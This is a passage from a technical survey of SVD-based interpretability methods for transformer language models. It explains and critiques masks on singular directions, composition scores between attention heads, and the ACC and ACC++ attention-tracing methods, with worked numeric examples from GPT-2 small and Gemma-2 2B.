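The 2-by-2 matrix from the earlier SVD example illustrates what such a mask selects. Its larger piece depends only on the input's component along (1, 1), and its smaller piece only on the component along (1, −1). Suppose the clean input is (2, 0) and the corrupt input is (0, 2).

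| Piece | Output on the clean input | Output on the corrupt input |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | (3, 9) | (3, 9) |
| Smaller | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| Sum | (6, 8) | (0, 10) |

The larger piece gives the same output on both inputs, so its mask can fall to 0 without effect. The mask on the smaller piece has to stay at 1 to reproduce the clean output, (6, 8). The circuit therefore contains only the smaller piece, even though the larger piece supplies (3, 9) of that output and setting it to zero would leave only (3, −1).

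A direction with a mask of 0 may therefore still be essential to the model, even though it isn't needed to tell the clean prompt from the corrupt one. When a circuit keeps 9% of the directions, the other 91% still run on corrupt inputs.

For QK matrices, by contrast, the mask only scales each direction, and a mask of 0 removes it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that mixing in corrupt inputs would put a second set of similarity scores into the same softmax, where the two sets would interfere. Clean and corrupt prompts also have nearly the same wording, so a corrupt score may be close to the clean one. Training would then push the mask to 0 even if the direction were useful.

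The larger piece in the example shows that this can happen to OV and MLP directions too. The masks therefore mean slightly different things for different matrices. A QK direction that does the same necessary job on every prompt should stay in the circuit, but an OV direction that does so can be left out.

Training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where $p$ is the full model's output distribution and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The second term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the masks. Ahmad and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00015. If the penalty is a plain sum over all masks, a fully open mask stays open only if closing it would raise the KL divergence by more than 0.00015.

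An L1 penalty is half as large for a mask of 0.5 as for a mask of 1, so masks can settle at intermediate values. Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as kept if its mask is above 0.01. They suggest that penalizing the number of open masks, as Edge Pruning does, might work instead.

### How many directions survive

Ahmad and colleagues trained masks for three tasks on a single graphics card, with 1,000 or 2,000 training prompts per task. Besides IOI and Greater-Than, they used Gender Pronoun, in which the model completes sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". They report the percentages of directions removed. The counts in the table are the remaining percentages multiplied by 37,020.

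| Task | Directions kept | KL | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.68%, or about 3,213 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.79%, or about 1,773 | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender Pronoun | 3.19%, or about 1,181 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues also give a higher figure for IOI, with 98.66% of directions removed. This figure seems to include directions with a singular value of zero, which have no effect. Including those, there are 239,772 directions, and the 3,213 kept are 1.34% of them. The same calculation reproduces the higher figures for the other two tasks, so the counts in the table are probably right.

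The masks lowered accuracy on IOI by 9 points. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test set had 1,000 prompts. The reported spreads of 0.05 and 0.07 are about what chance would produce between batches of 64 prompts, the batch size used.

Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked and full models have the same top prediction. They matched on only a third of Greater-Than prompts, but this task has many correct answers, so the masked model can differ from the full model and still be right. After "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", any number from 15 to 99 is correct, and a small change in the probabilities can change which one ranks first. The total probability of numbers above 14 would be a more useful measure, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report it, so their results don't show whether the masked model can still compare years.

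They write that the learned directions reach a much lower KL divergence than either random directions or those with the largest singular values, and refer readers to an appendix for the numbers, but none of its tables or figures contains this comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of the result comes from choosing the right directions and how much from leaving the other 91% running on corrupt inputs.

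The masks broadly agree with the published IOI circuit. On average, QK masks were highest in the name-movers, the backup name-movers and the negative name-movers. The high masks in the negative name-movers make sense because the loss uses KL divergence, which also let ACDC find these heads. The high masks in the backups are more surprising, since those heads contribute little in an intact model. They may contribute more here because partial masking weakens the name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues plot the masks but don't report how many of the kept directions belong to the circuit's 26 heads and how many to MLP blocks.

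### Three directions in head 9.6

Wang and colleagues labeled heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 all as "name-movers" because they attend to the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy it. Ahmad and colleagues looked at the separate QK directions that determine where head 9.6 attends. They number a head's directions from largest singular value to smallest, starting with S1.

| Direction | Mask | Where its scores are high | Where they are low |
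|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.53 | the first token, by a factor of 20 to 25 | every other token |
| S7 | 0.64 | people and things (average +3.52) | actions such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.44) |
| S28 | 0.97 | names, especially when first mentioned | words such as "the" and "of" |

S1 responds to the first token whatever the sentence is about, and Ahmad and colleagues found similar directions in other heads and on other tasks. The OV mask would probably remove a direction like S1, because such a direction does the same thing on clean and corrupt prompts.

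The model divides attention scores by 8 before applying the softmax. All else equal, the difference of 7.96 between the two averages for S7 therefore makes the head attend about 2.7 times as much to a typical person or thing as to a typical action. This helps a head that copies names, but it doesn't determine which name to copy. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", S7 gives "Jerry" a score of 2.87 and "Mary" a score of 2.78.

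S28 comes closer to distinguishing the right answer, because its score for "Kevin" drops from 5.22 on the first mention to 2.07 on the second. This drop would help the head filter out a repeated name, but the first mention of that name would still compete with the right answer. S28 is described as a name detector, but the word "and" also scores between 2.92 and 3.85, which is higher than some names on their second mention.

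Ahmad and colleagues conclude that head 9.6 does several independent computations. But S7 and S28 both steer attention towards names, so they could equally be two parts of the single job that Wang and colleagues described. The case for overlapping subfunctions is stronger when the jobs have different results, as with a head that copies digits in one text and completes web addresses in another. The SVD analysis adds detail to the label "name-mover" without showing that it is wrong. It also does not cover the copying, since all three directions belong to the QK matrix.

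### The other name-movers

The other two name-movers have a similar mix of directions.

| Head | Direction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | S1, S7 | favour the first token |
| 9.9 | S16 | scores second mentions of a name 2.31 lower than first mentions |
| 9.9 | S51 | favours names that appear early, and disfavours repeats |
| 10.0 | S1, S5 | favour the first token |
| 10.0 | S3 | gives low scores to words like "a", "the" and "and" |
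| 10.0 | S6 | favours names and places over verbs and function words |
| 10.0 | S7 | separates people and things from actions |
| 10.0 | S20 | favours the indirect object in 54–59% of cases |

Singular directions with the same number don't necessarily do the same thing in different heads. For example, S7 separates things from actions in heads 9.6 and 10.0, but responds to the first token in head 9.9.

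The effect of S16 in head 9.9 resembles that of the S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name-movers' attention to the repeated name. Lowering the score by 2.31 reduces attention by about a quarter after the division by 8. S16 may be where head 9.9 receives the S-inhibition signal, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this by changing what the S-inhibition heads write.

The evidence for S20 is weak. If 54–59% is how often it scores the indirect object above the subject, guessing would give 50%. The paper compares this range to GPT-2 small's own success rate on IOI, but the model almost always scores the right name higher.

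Ahmad and colleagues describe 13 directions in these three heads, compared with about 3,213 that the IOI masks keep. They based the descriptions on which tokens scored high or low. But names in IOI sentences differ from verbs in that they begin with a capital letter, appear in predictable positions, and refer to people, and a direction could respond to any of these differences.

Control prompts can help separate such explanations. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied SVD to the activations, not the weights, of selected heads in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some controls kept the answer the same but changed the computation, and others kept the format the same. The strongest directions sometimes followed the surface form of a prompt instead of the computation it required. Equivalent controls for head 9.6 might use lower-case names,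 capitalised verbs or unusual word orders.

### Several directions that find the same year

On the Greater-Than task, Ahmad and colleagues found several directions in head 9.1 that attend to the same token, the last two digits of the first year ("14" in "1314"). The "top token" column shows how often each direction gives those digits its highest score.

| Direction in head 9.1 | Average score | Top token | Mask |
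|---|---|---|---|
| S31 | 7.09 | 100% | 1.00 |
| S3 | 4.79 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| S26 | 1.86 | 90.9% | 0.00003 |
| S59 | 2.94 | 81.8% | 1.00 |
| S37 | 4.71 | 81.5% | 1.00 |
| S32 | 3.90 | 72.7% | 1.00 |

Ahmad and colleagues call these directions redundant, but the masks suggest otherwise. If S31 could do the job alone, the penalty should have closed the masks on S3, S32, S37 and S59. All four stayed at 1, so each seems to add something, perhaps by making the total score high enough to outweigh other tokens. One computation may also need several directions. Recognising "14", "37" and "82" as numbers to compare could involve different patterns in the residual stream, and SVD would then divide a single job into several pieces. (Whether singular vectors match the divisions that the model itself uses is a separate question.)

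S26 shows that labels can be misleading. It picks out the year on more than 90% of prompts, so someone looking only at its scores would include it in the circuit. But training closed its mask almost completely, probably because its scores are small.

Head 6.9 depends more on one direction. S2 gives the year its highest score on every prompt and averages 10.7, more than twice the average of any other direction listed for that head. The other listed directions score the year highest on 83.3%, 83.3%, 66.7% and 50% of prompts. These are all multiples of one sixth, so they may come from as few as six prompts. In head 5.5, S15 has the highest average score of all, at 19.1, and several other directions also pick out the year.

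### Logit receptors

An OV direction always writes along the same line in the residual stream. Only the amount changes from prompt to prompt. Multiplying the written direction by the model's final matrix gives a fixed list of the tokens it raises and lowers, which Ahmad and colleagues call a logit receptor. If $\nu$ is the attention-weighted average of a head's inputs, with a 1 in front, the direct contribution to the logits is

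$$\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot\nu)\;W_U u_k$$

where $W_U$ is the final matrix. $W_U u_k$ is the fixed list, and $v_k\cdot\nu$ is the activation, a single number that depends on the prompt. The formula leaves out the final normalisation and anything that later components do with the direction, so it describes heads near the end of the model best.

Several directions in the Gender Pronoun task have lists that are easy to read. The last number in each label is the rank of the singular value, counting from zero.

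| Direction | Tokens it writes towards | Singular value | Activation on "he" prompts | Activation on "she" prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9.H7.SV1 | his, he, himself | 8.87 | +0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| L11.H8.SV6 | his, him, he | 6.52 | +0.134 | −0.412 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV0 | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | +0.652 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV1 | her, she, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | +0.512 | 0.82 |
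| L11.H7.SV0 | herself, her, she | 22.07 | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.00001 |

The first four directions respond in opposite ways to the two kinds of prompt. L11.H7.SV0 has a much larger singular value and also writes towards feminine words, but it adds about 16.7 units of its written direction on "he" prompts and 17.1 on "she" prompts, so it does almost nothing to distinguish them. Choosing the directions with the largest singular values would therefore select a direction that isn't needed for the task.

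L11.H7.SV0 is like the larger piece in the 2-by-2 example. Its mask is near 0, so it receives corrupt input in the circuit and still writes towards "her" as strongly as before. Removing that constant push might change the model's answers considerably, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't report such a test. The mask therefore shows only that variation in this direction is unimportant to the choice of pronoun.

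### Swapping the pronouns

To test whether the gendered directions affect the model's answers, Ahmad and colleagues replaced their activations with averages from prompts of the other gender. For each direction, they added this to the residual stream after the last layer:

$$c\,\sigma_k\,(a'_k - a_k)\,u_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activation on the current prompt, $a'_k$ is the average for the other gender, and $c$ is an amplification factor. At $c = 1$, the swap changes each direction by about as much as it normally varies between genders.

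The test used 150 "he" prompts and 156 "she" prompts. Before the swap, the correct pronoun's logit was higher by an average of 2.53 on the "he" prompts and 2.84 on the "she" prompts. The table gives the logit difference after the swap, which is negative when the wrong pronoun has the higher logit. The percentage is the share of the model's original "he" or "she" predictions that flipped.

| Prompts | Directions swapped | No amplification | Factor 2 | Factor 5 |
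|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | all | −1.10 (83.5%) | −3.82 (100%) | −11.80 (100%) |
| "she" | all | +1.01 (4.7%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −9.87 (100%) |
| "he" | masculine only | +0.60 (8.9%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | −3.53 (100%) |
| "she" | feminine only | +2.05 (2.8%) | +0.35 (12.3%) | −4.75 (99.1%) |

Without amplification, swapping all the directions flips 83.5% of "he" predictions but only 4.7% of "she" predictions. Flipping nearly all of both requires amplification by a factor of 5. *Beyond Components* reports in its main text that scalar interventions flip the pronouns with perfect accuracy, but this is true only with amplification.

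The difference between "he" and "she" prompts is puzzling, because the two swaps should on average add the same vector with opposite signs and so have similar effects. The effects are similar in one respect, since going from no amplification to a factor of 2 lowers the logit difference by 2.72 on "he" prompts and by 2.74 on "she" prompts.

These straight lines give logit differences of 1.62 and 3.75 when extended back to a factor of 0, where nothing changes. The measured values without a swap were 2.53 and 2.84, so both extrapolated values are off by 0.91 in the direction of "she". Swapping only the masculine or only the feminine directions gives almost the same extrapolated values, 1.64 and 3.75.

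So something other than the swapped directions seems to shift every result towards "she" by about 0.9. Perhaps one calculation includes a bias term that the other leaves out. A run with a factor of 0 would have revealed the problem, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report one. Without this shift, the unamplified swap would leave an average logit difference of about −0.2 on "he" prompts and +0.1 on "she" prompts. It would then flip the model's preference on perhaps half the prompts of each type, and the directions would account for most of that preference on both types.

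The amplified results are weaker evidence, because adding enough of the swap's vector must eventually change the answer, whether or not the model normally relies on these directions. The vector points towards one pronoun and away from the other, and the swap adds it directly before the final normalisation and output matrix. At a factor of 20, the logit difference reaches about −42, far outside the model's normal range. Ahmad and colleagues also report no comparison with other directions and no test of how the swap affects the model's predictions on ordinary text.

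### Singular directions in MLP blocks

Ahmad and colleagues trained masks on MLP matrices but interpreted only attention directions. MLP input directions are harder to interpret because a nonlinear function is applied to their combined contributions. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and two directions contribute 3 and −1 to it. The neuron outputs 2, but the first direction alone would produce 3 and the second alone would produce 0, so the effect of one depends on the other. Directions of the output matrix don't have this problem because they come after the nonlinear function, and their contributions add up.

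*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) focuses on MLP blocks and requires no training. It splits the MLP matrices into rank-1 pieces called detector-effector units. The detector is a singular vector that responds to a pattern in the input, and the strength of its response scales the effector, a second vector that carries meaning for the output. To find which units matter, the paper uses Subspace Contribution Analysis, which measures each unit's direct contribution to a prediction.

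In experiments on the GPT-2 family, Xue and Andrzejak identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train sparse autoencoders or transcoders. The speed makes sense, because SVD takes one calculation per matrix while an autoencoder has to be trained on a large amount of text. But a direct contribution leaves out anything later components do with the output. Xue and Andrzejak also score the units individually, whereas a trained mask selects a set of directions that work together.

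SVD of a whole MLP matrix may miss important structure. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) divided each MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B into tiles of 512 neurons and applied SVD to each tile. For each direction, they measured the share of the block's squared output length that lies along it, minus the share for a random direction. In layer 12, this difference averaged 12.2% for directions from tiles and 1.5% for directions from the whole matrix.

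The higher average for tiles doesn't show that they capture more of what the block writes, because tile directions can overlap. Each set has 36 directions, which for the tiles means two from each of 18. The whole-matrix directions are at right angles to each other, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 100%, and their average can't exceed 2.8%. At 1.5% each, they cover about half of the output. The tile directions' shares would add up to 439%, which is possible only if many of them point in similar directions and count the same output repeatedly.

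### Larger models and missing connections

Ahmad and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small, and list larger models and harder reasoning tasks as open questions. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined singular vectors in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured how much information each of 800 words carries by how far the word shifts a model's answers to 150 questions, such as whether the word is male or female. A famous name like "Newton" generally carries more information than a common word.

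Cho and colleagues found that more informative words have larger components along the singular vectors of attention heads, especially the reading directions of OV matrices. They also used an automated method to describe what the singular vectors respond to. Their work suggests that singular directions are worth interpreting in larger models too, but they did not train masks to find the directions that a particular task needs. Their result also offers another explanation for some of the labels in GPT-2 small. A direction that scores "Kevin" above "the" might respond to informative words in general rather than to people specifically.

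Even if every label were correct, the masks also wouldn't show how directions connect, because they select directions within each matrix separately. Suppose the circuit keeps one direction from S-inhibition head 8.6 and another from name-mover head 9.6. The masks would look the same whether or not the second direction reads what the first writes. To tell these cases apart, one has to compare the directions that earlier components write with the directions that head 9.6 reads.

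## How can directions trace what one component tells another?

An edge between two whole components shows that something passes between them, but not what it is. If we can find the direction that carries the influence, we can label the edge with it. Researchers first looked for these directions by comparing weight matrices, without running the model, and later by breaking down attention scores on individual prompts.

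### Channels in the weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit influence name-mover head 9.9. They started from an existing measure, the composition score, which compares what one head writes with what another reads. For an influence on the later head's query, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^\top W_{QK} \rVert}{\lVert W_{OV} \rVert\,\lVert W_{QK} \rVert}$$

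where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head, $W_{QK}$ belongs to the later one, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. For whole heads, the scores were mostly noise. Pairs of heads known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs.

The scores became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 singular directions and scored each one separately. For a direction that writes along $u$, the score reduces to $\lVert u^\top W_{QK} \rVert / \lVert W_{QK} \rVert$, which measures how strongly the later head reads $u$. The squared score of the whole head is an average of the 64 squared scores, weighted by the squared singular values, so one strong channel gets diluted. If all the singular values are equal, one direction scores 0.4 and the other 63 score 0.05, the whole head scores about 0.07, compared with 0.05 if all 64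 directions scored 0.05.

One direction in head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the head's average. Merullo and colleagues number directions from zero, so this one, 8.6.2, has the third-largest singular value. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two directions that stood out.

To test these directions, they measured how much more head 9.9 attends to the right name than to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the top direction from one S-inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, though the effect was small for head 7.3. Keeping only the top direction in every S-inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the direction with the largest singular value in each head lowered it to 0.04.

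In their main experiment, they replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that 8.10.1 writes. Depending on the sign of the multiple, head 9.9 attended less to either the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was the right answer. The inserted vector contained no information from the prompt, so this direction seems to carry the position signal that Wang and colleagues had inferred from patching. Random heads and other directions did not have this effect.

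Merullo and colleagues also swapped the signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the model's answer on 35% of prompts. The channel therefore accounts for most of the model's preference between the names, but swapping the signals usually leaves the model nearly undecided rather than reversing its choice.

The same heads are active when GPT-2 small is given a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three of the directions to values chosen for the position of the right answer, which raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. The result shows that the directions can control which object the model selects, but it isn't a general improvement to the model, because they had to know where the answer was to choose the values.

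Their method needed a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. It also found no standout direction between previous-token heads and induction heads, where the influence goes through the key. Comparing weights can show only that a channel exists, not whether the model uses it on a given prompt.

### Splitting an attention score

One can find out what a head uses on a given prompt by splitting its attention score. Before the division by 8, the score of source position $s$ for destination $d$ is

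$$x_d^\top W_{QK}\,x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_d)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

with one term for each singular direction of the QK matrix. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked at cases where a head in GPT-2 small puts more than half of its attention on one token. They set aside the largest group of terms that add up to zero or less, and kept the rest. They usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three.

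The number is small partly because the rule lets negative terms cancel many of the positive ones. Even with 64 random numbers whose total is modestly positive, keeping four or five can be enough. The same directions also recur, which is better evidence. Across 256 IOI prompts, S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six, and previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense for a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical in every respect.

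Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head writes along the directions they had kept. When they used all 64 directions for name-mover 9.9, many earlier heads seemed to matter. With only the kept directions, head 8.6 stood out, followed by two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9.

### From ACC to ACC++

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends from one token to another, ACC looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the fewest directions, without which the head would not have attended there. It needs only one forward pass and no corrupt prompts.

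The softmax makes this difficult because a head's attention to one token depends on its scores for all the others. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, Franco and Crovella replace the attention weight with relative attention, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Relative attention is a sum of contributions, so one can divide it exactly among components and directions. But it can be a poor guide to the real weight. If three tokens have scores of 4, 5 and 0 after scaling, the first has a relative attention of 1.5 but gets only 27% of the attention, less than an equal share.

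ACC++, the refined version from Franco and colleagues, works with the real attention weight.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with an attention weight above a threshold $\tau$. The threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens available to attend to, so it is about 17% with 15 tokens.
2. Split the output of every earlier component along the head's 64 singular directions. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.
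3. Compute how much each candidate adds to the score of every available token, and use integrated gradients to estimate its effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidates with the highest estimates, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below $\tau$. The removed candidates become labelled edges into the head.
5. Repeat the procedure for each earlier attention head that these edges come from, and continue towards the input.

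Steps 2 to 4 run separately for signals at the destination, which affect the query, and signals at the source positions, which affect the keys. The trace begins with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.

For candidate $i$, the estimate in step 3 is

$$IG_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\,\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where $c_{ij}$ is what the candidate adds to the score of token $j$, after the division by 8, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention to token $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, attention changes from an equal split to the real pattern. The bracket is the candidate's contribution to the chosen token minus its average contribution to all the tokens, weighted by their attention. A signal that raises every score equally gets an estimate of zero.

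Many newer models, including Pythia and Gemma, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position. The rotation prevented Merullo and colleagues from calculating composition scores for queries and keys in such models, but not for values. ACC needed a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ applies the rotation to the inputs, so it needs only one SVD per head. In these models, however, the same label corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each token position.

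### An example with two components and two directions

Suppose a head at the last token can attend only to "Mary" or "John", and that two earlier components, A and B, write to the last token. The head's QK matrix has two singular directions. Each unit written along direction 1 adds 2 to Mary's score and nothing to John's. Each unit written along direction 2 adds 1 to both scores. Component A writes 1.5 along direction 1 and 1 along direction 2, while B writes 0.5 and 3. This gives four candidate signals:

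| Signal | Added to Mary's score | Added to John's score | Estimated effect on attention to Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direction 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A, direction 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, direction 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B, direction 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 0.48 |

The scores of 8 and 4 give Mary 98% of the attention. The estimates add up to 0.48, the difference between 98% and an equal split.

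A and B each add 4 to Mary's score, but B adds most of that to the other name's score too, and this shared amount has no effect on where the head attends. Looking at Mary's score alone would make A and B seem equally important.

A threshold of 2.5 divided by the number of tokens would be more than 1 with only two tokens, so we use 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. ACC++ first removes A's signal along direction 1. The scores drop to 5 and 4, and attention to Mary falls to 73%. This is below the threshold, so the search stops. The result is one edge from A to the head, labeled "direction 1".

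ACC would have returned two edges because it keeps enough contributions to account for all of Mary's relative attention. That attention is 8 − 4 = 4, of which A supplies 3 and B supplies 1 along direction 1. ACC++ stops sooner, so its graph is smaller but omits B's contribution. With a threshold of 0.7, ACC++ would have included B.

### How large and how readable the graphs are

Franco and colleagues report that, on IOI, ACC++ reduced the average graph from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The smaller graphs matched previously published circuits about as well as ACC's graphs did. Most signals used just one singular direction. These graphs count a head separately for each pair of tokens it connects, so their edge counts aren't directly comparable with those for ACDC or Edge Pruning.

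Tracing a prompt in GPT-2 small took 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors, and tracing one in Gemma-2 2B took about a minute on an A100 graphics card.

Even 154 edges are a lot to label by hand, so Franco and colleagues automated the work. For each signal, they searched 10,000 texts for the pairs of tokens that matched it best. One language model wrote a short description from the top 40 examples. A second model then checked the description against 20 of those examples and 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the second model matched the description to the top examples significantly more often than to the random ones.

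| Model | Signals described | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 70% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 65% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a typical description in Gemma-2 2B is only slightly informative. For comparison, Franco and colleagues cite a median of 76% for sparse autoencoder features in another study. The test is also fairly lenient, because the first model had already seen the 20 top examples when it wrote the description. Fresh examples would better show whether the descriptions generalise.

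### Different circuits for the same task

Earlier methods usually average over many prompts to find one circuit for IOI. Franco and colleagues started with 3,000 prompts and traced a separate circuit for each one the model answered correctly. The prompts combined 15 wordings with two orders of names. In the ABBA order, the correct name comes first, as in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the BABA order, it comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

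They treated each circuit as a set, measured the difference between two circuits by the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, and grouped similar circuits. They did this at three levels, using nodes, edges, and pairs of an edge and a singular direction.

The distance between two prompts can depend on the level at which we compare them. Suppose both prompts have an edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9, but one uses direction 3 and the other uses direction 12. Their distance is 0 if we compare nodes or edges, and 1 if we include the directions.

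Nodes gave the weakest grouping. It improved with edges and was clearest with pairs of edges and directions, where the three models differed:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two separate families, one for ABBA and one for BABA.
- In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording, and the order of the names made little difference.
- In Gemma-2 2B, there was some tendency to group by order, but many groups mixed both orders and several wordings.

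In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues compared the signals that heads received in the most typical circuit from each family, ABBA and BABA. Some signals were nearly the same in both circuits, such as those into head 5.9. In other cases, different heads carried similar signals, such as head 3.2 in the BABA circuit and head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Name-mover head 9.9 was in both circuits, but the signals that shaped its query pointed in partly opposite directions between the two.

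The automatic descriptions suggest a reason. In the BABA example, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" and copies it. This description came mostly from code and formulas with pairs such as "x" and "y" or "a1" and "a2". In the ABBA example, the correct name is the first item, and head 9.9 responds to more general signals about lists and repeated structures.

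A search over heads would list head 9.9 as a name-mover in both cases and miss this difference. However, Franco and colleagues may overstate how different the two mechanisms are. In *Talking Heads*, a single direction could turn attention away from either name, depending on its sign. A change of sign could explain why the query signals point in opposite directions, but not why the key signals are nearly unrelated.

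The model can also use the same basic strategy for wordings in separate families. Pythia-160M separates a wording with "working at the store" from one with "commuting to the station". Their typical circuits are much alike, but the second wording contains "to" twice, and head 4.5 attends an additional time at the final "to". Franco and colleagues suggest that this helps the model identify which "to" introduces the missing name.

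### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated four IOI wordings into Spanish, French and Portuguese. They traced 800 prompts, including the English ones, in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the heads and MLP blocks in these circuits were active in all four languages. But when they compared pairs of edges and directions, the circuits grouped by language. So the languages seem to share components, but the signals between those components often differ.

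Some of these differences may come from the names rather than the language, because Franco and colleagues chose names that were natural in each language. Repeating the test with the same names in every language would help separate the two effects.

In Gemma-2 2B, languages with more similar grammar or closer ancestry had more similar circuits. The comparison covered only six pairs of languages, and three of the four languages are closely related, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between English and the other three.

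Franco and colleagues also gave Gemma-2 2B an English sentence about receiving a book and a card, followed by a French translation that stopped at "une", just before the word for "card". The model assigned the right word, "carte", a probability of 99%. Without the English sentence, the probability fell to about 8%. The trace included two heads that attend from the French "une" to the English "card". These heads did not appear when the researchers traced the model's second choice, "lettre". Many of the other signals matched those in an English-only version of the prompt.

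### What the traces leave out

ACC++ explains only attention, so when the search reaches an MLP block that writes a signal, it doesn't trace the block's inputs. This can leave out much of the computation. In the translation example, four MLP blocks supplied about two thirds of the traced direct contributions to the "carte" logit, while the two heads that attended to "card" supplied about 19%.

The method also doesn't trace what heads copy. Merullo and colleagues found that duplicate-token head 3.0 influences the S-inhibition heads through their values, but ACC++ leaves out such an edge unless it also affects where the S-inhibition heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) describes another way to break down attention, designed for the attribution graphs of learned features.

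A signal can cause a head to attend to a token without contributing to the answer. Heads often put most of their attention on the first token when they have nothing useful to copy, and ACC can also find the signals that cause this. A head may also copy something that later components don't use, or that another head would have supplied anyway.

One therefore has to test separately whether the signals affect the answer. Franco and Crovella (2024) removed individual signals from GPT-2 small and measured the logit difference between the two names. Removing almost any signal they tested lowered the logit difference, and strengthening the signals raised it. These edits usually changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%. Some edits had little effect, though. When they removed the signals written by heads 0.9 and 0.11 only at the inputs of the heads that the trace had linked to them,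 the logit difference fell less than when they removed those signals from the residual stream altogether. This suggests that other routes carried the same information.

For ACC++, Franco and colleagues found that changing the selected signals affected IOI performance more than changing random ones. This supports the selection as a whole, but not each of the graph's 154 edges individually. The labels also depend on using SVD to define the candidates, and another split of the same QK matrix might explain the same attention weight differently.

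## Are singular vectors the model's own directions?

SVD returns 64 singular directions for any QK matrix of full rank, even one filled with random numbers. Masks and traces built on these directions describe the model's computation only if the model computes along them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption "lacks formal justification".

The idea goes back to 2022, when researchers multiplied the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's OV and MLP matrices by the model's output matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. Many of the lists had a clear subject, such as fire or politics, while random matrices gave meaningless lists. Removing the "fire" direction from one head lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing the head's other directions did.

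Related words have similar output vectors, though, so any direction near a group of them gives a coherent list. A better test would have compared singular vectors with other directions that the same head can write, rather than with random matrices. The method also worked much less well for QK matrices, which ACC++ relies on.

### When singular vectors should match

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when the singular vectors of a QK matrix point the same way as directions that the model uses. They call these directions "features", but "concept directions" is a clearer name because they don't come from an autoencoder. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

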